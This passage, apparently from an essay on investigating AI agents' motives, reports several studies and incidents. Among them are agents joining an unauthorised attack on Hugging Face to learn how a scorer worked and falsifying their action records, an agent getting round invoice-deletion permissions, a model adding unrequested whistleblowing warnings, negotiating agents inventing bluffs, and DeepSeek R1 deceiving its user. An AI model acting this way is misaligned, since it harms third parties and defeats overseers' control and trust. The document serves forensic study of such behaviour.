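The first row distinguishes a fluke from a misreading or an aim, but it can't tell a misreading from an aim. An agent that misreads the instruction 70 per cent of the time has a stable disposition, which a clearer instruction would fix. If the agent is instead aiming for a low count, the company has to change how it measures the work, or the developer has to change the training.

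Real results will be harder to interpret, because a clearer instruction may also suggest to the agent that the manager is paying attention. An agent that was aiming for a low count might then stop. The investigator can check for this by sending a message that sounds just as attentive but leaves the meaning of "clear" open.

A fluke can also be deliberate, because a language-model agent can make an unlikely draw early on, write down a plan and then follow it for hours. The vacuum, by contrast, made a fresh draw each time it faced the stool. Suppose that in its one bad run out of 200, the agent decided to cut the count, found that it lacked permission to delete invoices and got round the restriction. It was aiming for a low count in that run, even though it seldom does. The developer needs the overall rate to decide how urgent the problem is. To judge the incident, the investigator should also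 restart the agent from a point after the plan appears and see what it does when something blocks the plan.

### Why a model warned the investors

Aditya and Gerson, in *Why Did My Model Do That?*, used this method on language models whose motives were unclear. In one test, the model had to improve a company's email asking investors for money. Among the company's files, it found an internal legal review showing that the main client, a government agency in Myanmar, used the product for surveillance of an ethnic minority. In 65 per cent of runs, Kimi K2.5, an openly available model, added a warning to the email, an act the researchers call whistleblowing.

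The researchers first replaced the surveillance material with something mundane, and the rate fell to zero, which showed that the model was responding to the surveillance and not to a quirk of the set-up. They then read its reasoning, listed its possible motives and removed the material behind each one. Removing the ethical content lowered the rate from 65 to 35 per cent. Removing either the legal concerns or the risk to investors lowered it by about 10 points. The rate fell to about 3 per cent only when they removed several motives together.

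Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference by itself, but it did once the stronger motives were gone, so testing one feature at a time would have missed its effect. An investigator who changes single features of a policy map can miss effects for the same reason. The evidence for such small effects is also weaker. In one comparison, changing the country lowered the rate from 18 to 13 per cent, a gap that would take roughly 800 runs of each version to detect reliably.

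The researchers also changed who would receive the email. The model gave a warning in 88 per cent of runs when writing to the company's board, 29 per cent to a reporter, 23 per cent to a regulator and 11 per cent to landlords. Aditya and Gerson conclude that the recipient's financial stake matters, since a model driven purely by ethics would have warned all recipients at more similar rates. That is plausible, but a board, unlike a reporter, is also entitled to see its own company's legal review. In some runs where the model gave no warning, it reasoned that the document was internal. Changing the recipient changes both the financial stake and the right to know, so a further test should vary them separately.

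The model's own explanations were a poor guide to how much each motive mattered. They included many reasons for its warnings, and removing the most frequent one didn't have the largest effect. The explanations were still useful because they supplied the list of motives to test.

In another test, the model DeepSeek R1 deceived its user, which seemed to show a bad motive. The researchers traced the deception to a tendency to stay consistent with its earlier behaviour, which they had written into its context. Other models didn't do this. An investigator who restores a context therefore has to include the agent's own earlier messages, and should try changing those too.

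Aditya and Gerson say they often could not independently check a model's real motive, so they checked whether different methods agreed. Their results are strongest where one change almost eliminates a behaviour and weakest where several motives overlap, as in the email case.

### Persistence as a sign of purpose

Courts often infer purpose from persistence. Someone who tries the front door, then the back door and then a window probably means to get in. Gervais and Nay tested whether AI agents persist like this. They asked an agent to build a small web server with a login system and sabotaged its work with missing software, file permission errors, network port conflicts and corrupted settings. They randomly varied the order and severity of the failures over fifty trials.

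The agent hardly ever repeated a command that had failed. It usually tried something else, and sometimes rewrote the program in another language. It didn't always succeed, but it never switched to a different task. Some trials were counted as giving up even though the agent had written a complete program, because the sabotage prevented it from running the program. The agent finished most often when all four kinds of failure were present, apparently because small fixes couldn't work and it had to start over. This last result needs to be replicated, because fifty trials leave few at each level of severity.

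By the same calculation as before, seeing no change of goal in fifty trials is still compatible with a rate of change of almost 6 per cent. A larger problem in applying the result to an accident is that the agent persisted with a goal someone had given it, whereas after an accident the dispute is usually about whether the harm was a goal at all. To use persistence as evidence about the lost invoices, the investigator would have to put an obstacle in the way of deleting them and see whether the agent looks for a way round it. If it does, it is pursuing the deletion, though it may still believe that the manager wants this.

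In a second experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence in a hundred sessions. One had instructions to keep the cost down and the other to maximise revenue. They reached agreement every time, usually in under half the permitted rounds. They also invented budget limits and cost constraints that weren't in their instructions. Nobody had told them to bluff, so an operator can't assume that an agent will be honest just because its instructions don't mention lying.

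Gervais and Nay use the results to argue about what the people who deploy such agents can claim not to know. They don't conclude that the agents themselves had guilty minds. Recklessness requires awareness of the risk, so as evidence accumulates that agents work round obstacles and bluff, a company that deploys one in finance or healthcare without safeguards will find it harder to claim that it didn't expect the harm. They would reserve negligence for risks that nobody has yet documented. They add that a company that avoids testing its agent could count as wilfully blind, which the law treats much like knowledge.

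This argument is stronger evidence of what a company should have known than of what it knew. A published experiment with a web server doesn't show that a particular furniture company was aware that its agent might delete invoices. Wilful blindness isn't easy to prove either, because the Model Penal Code requires awareness of a high probability, and skipping a test doesn't by itself establish that. A developer's own stress tests would be much stronger evidence, particularly if they had shown the same behaviour before release.

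The experiments took place in controlled settings and covered only a few aspects of behaviour. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, built and ran them and did the first evaluation of the results, with little human guidance. Gervais and Nay present this as a further sign of agents' growing autonomy, but it is also a reason for a person to check the classifications.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

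In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills on a set of practice targets. Each agent had to break into its target in a specified way and return a piece of data as proof. The test's creators estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets were impossible to break into that way. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and datasets.

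METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) tried to establish the agents' motives. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research had access to more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. They examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. Of these, 97 showed an interest in how the test's automatic scorer worked, 89 in finding solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 in helping the other agents. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 per cent and finding solutions or records for about 30 per cent.

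The agents seem to have understood their task. In the records that METR checked for this, agents often wrote that the attack was outside what they were supposed to do. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". At least one agent refused to take part because it judged the attack malicious, but most carried on. The records are good evidence that the agents chose the break-in as a means to a passing score, which makes it deliberate even if none of them wanted to harm anyone.

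Only the written records could have revealed this motive. The agents had already worked out the data they needed to return, but they believed the scorer would read their records and reject an answer obtained the wrong way. OpenAI had not included that check. An investigator who looked only at the real scoring system would have found no reason for the attack, because the agents could already have passed.

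There is some reason to trust the agents' written reasoning. Many wanted to falsify the record of their actions but showed no interest in disguising their reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read it. OpenAI also tries to avoid training on its models' reasoning, so the agents had less reason to learn to make it look good. But Kimi's reasoning, which as far as anyone knows wasn't written for show either, was still wrong about which motive mattered most.

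Attempts at concealment are also evidence, because they suggest that the agent expected someone or something to object, which counts against a simple misunderstanding. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) grades incidents on two scales: how far an agent knowingly went beyond its user's limits, and what it did to avoid detection. Separate scales are sensible because an agent can overstep openly. In the Hugging Face case, the agents mostly tried to deceive the scorer and automatic security checks. METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to hide from people.

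The records were incomplete, and about 7 per cent contained entries that agents had falsified, although the falsifications METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. There was far too much text for people to read, so AI agents did much of the analysis. This included sorting motives, which the investigators had no time to check in detail. These AI analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5 per cent of the attackers. They tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and may have made its conduct sound more innocent than it was.

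Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for some hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent soon joined in. The agents read each other's messages, took assignments from one another and sometimes gave the others' participation as a reason to continue, so statistically they were closer to one large event than to 533 separate reruns. The 90 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate of how often an agent working alone would attack.

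Reruns could have answered some of these questions, but about 95 per cent of the attackers were instances of an unreleased model that METR couldn't run. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers had no access either. With access, an investigator could have applied the behavioural test that Ward and colleagues propose, by giving an agent a full description of the scorer at the start and watching whether it still joined the attack. Other reruns could have replaced the impossible target with a possible one, or removed the messages from other agents. Running the same tests on GPT-5.6 Sol would have provided little evidence about the unreleased model.

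Deactivating a model after an attack like this is a reasonable precaution. But whoever does it should keep a copy that investigators can run in isolation, together with the tools and messages the agents had at the time. Otherwise investigators will have only the reasoning records and no way to test them.

### Attack rates in a simulation

The Hugging Face investigators had plenty of written reasoning but no reruns of the main model. By contrast, a tester who repeats a simulation many times can measure how often a model does something. For example, a new model might carry out an attack nobody requested in 15 of 50 simulated runs, while an older model does so in 3 of 50.

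The new model's attack rate is 30 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 19 to 44 per cent. The older model's interval is about 2 to 16 per cent. These intervals are enough to conclude that the new model attacks more often in this simulation, but not to say how much more often.

The attack rates alone don't show either model's goal. The new model might have attacked as a shortcut to finishing its task, or because it wrongly treated off-limits targets as permitted. It might also have tried no more often than the other model but succeeded more because it was more skilled. To distinguish these explanations, a tester would count attempts as well as completed attacks, state the limits more plainly in some runs, and make the permitted route easier in others. If the new model stopped attacking once the permitted route was easy, the attack was probably a means of finishing the task.

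A run without an attack isn't always evidence of restraint either. *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes how the institute reviewed 6,390 records from its tests, looking for problems such as refusals and faulty tools. If a tool breaks before the agent has a chance to attack, the run is no evidence of what the agent would have done. If this had happened in 20 of the older model's 50 runs, its 3 attacks would have come from 30 usable runs, and the rate would be 10 per cent instead of 6.

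An agent may also act differently because it recognises that it is being tested. It might behave better than usual because it expects to be graded, or take more liberties because it thinks nothing in the simulation is real. Aditya and Gerson distinguish an agent that merely notices an artificial setting from one that works out what the test is measuring. Only the second can tailor its behaviour to the test. In fewer than 10 per cent of runs in their email experiment, Kimi mentioned that it might be in a test, and it warned the investors about equally often whether or not it mentioned this. The researchers left the runs that mentioned a test out of their main analysis.

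This is reassuring about the email, but it covers only the suspicions that Kimi wrote down. A stronger check would be to vary the scenario's realism and see whether the rate changes. Reruns of a real incident give the agent fewer clues that anything is staged, since most of the context is genuine. But an agent that knows it is in a test can still do real damage. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew that a scorer would grade them, and many attacked the company to find out how they would be graded.
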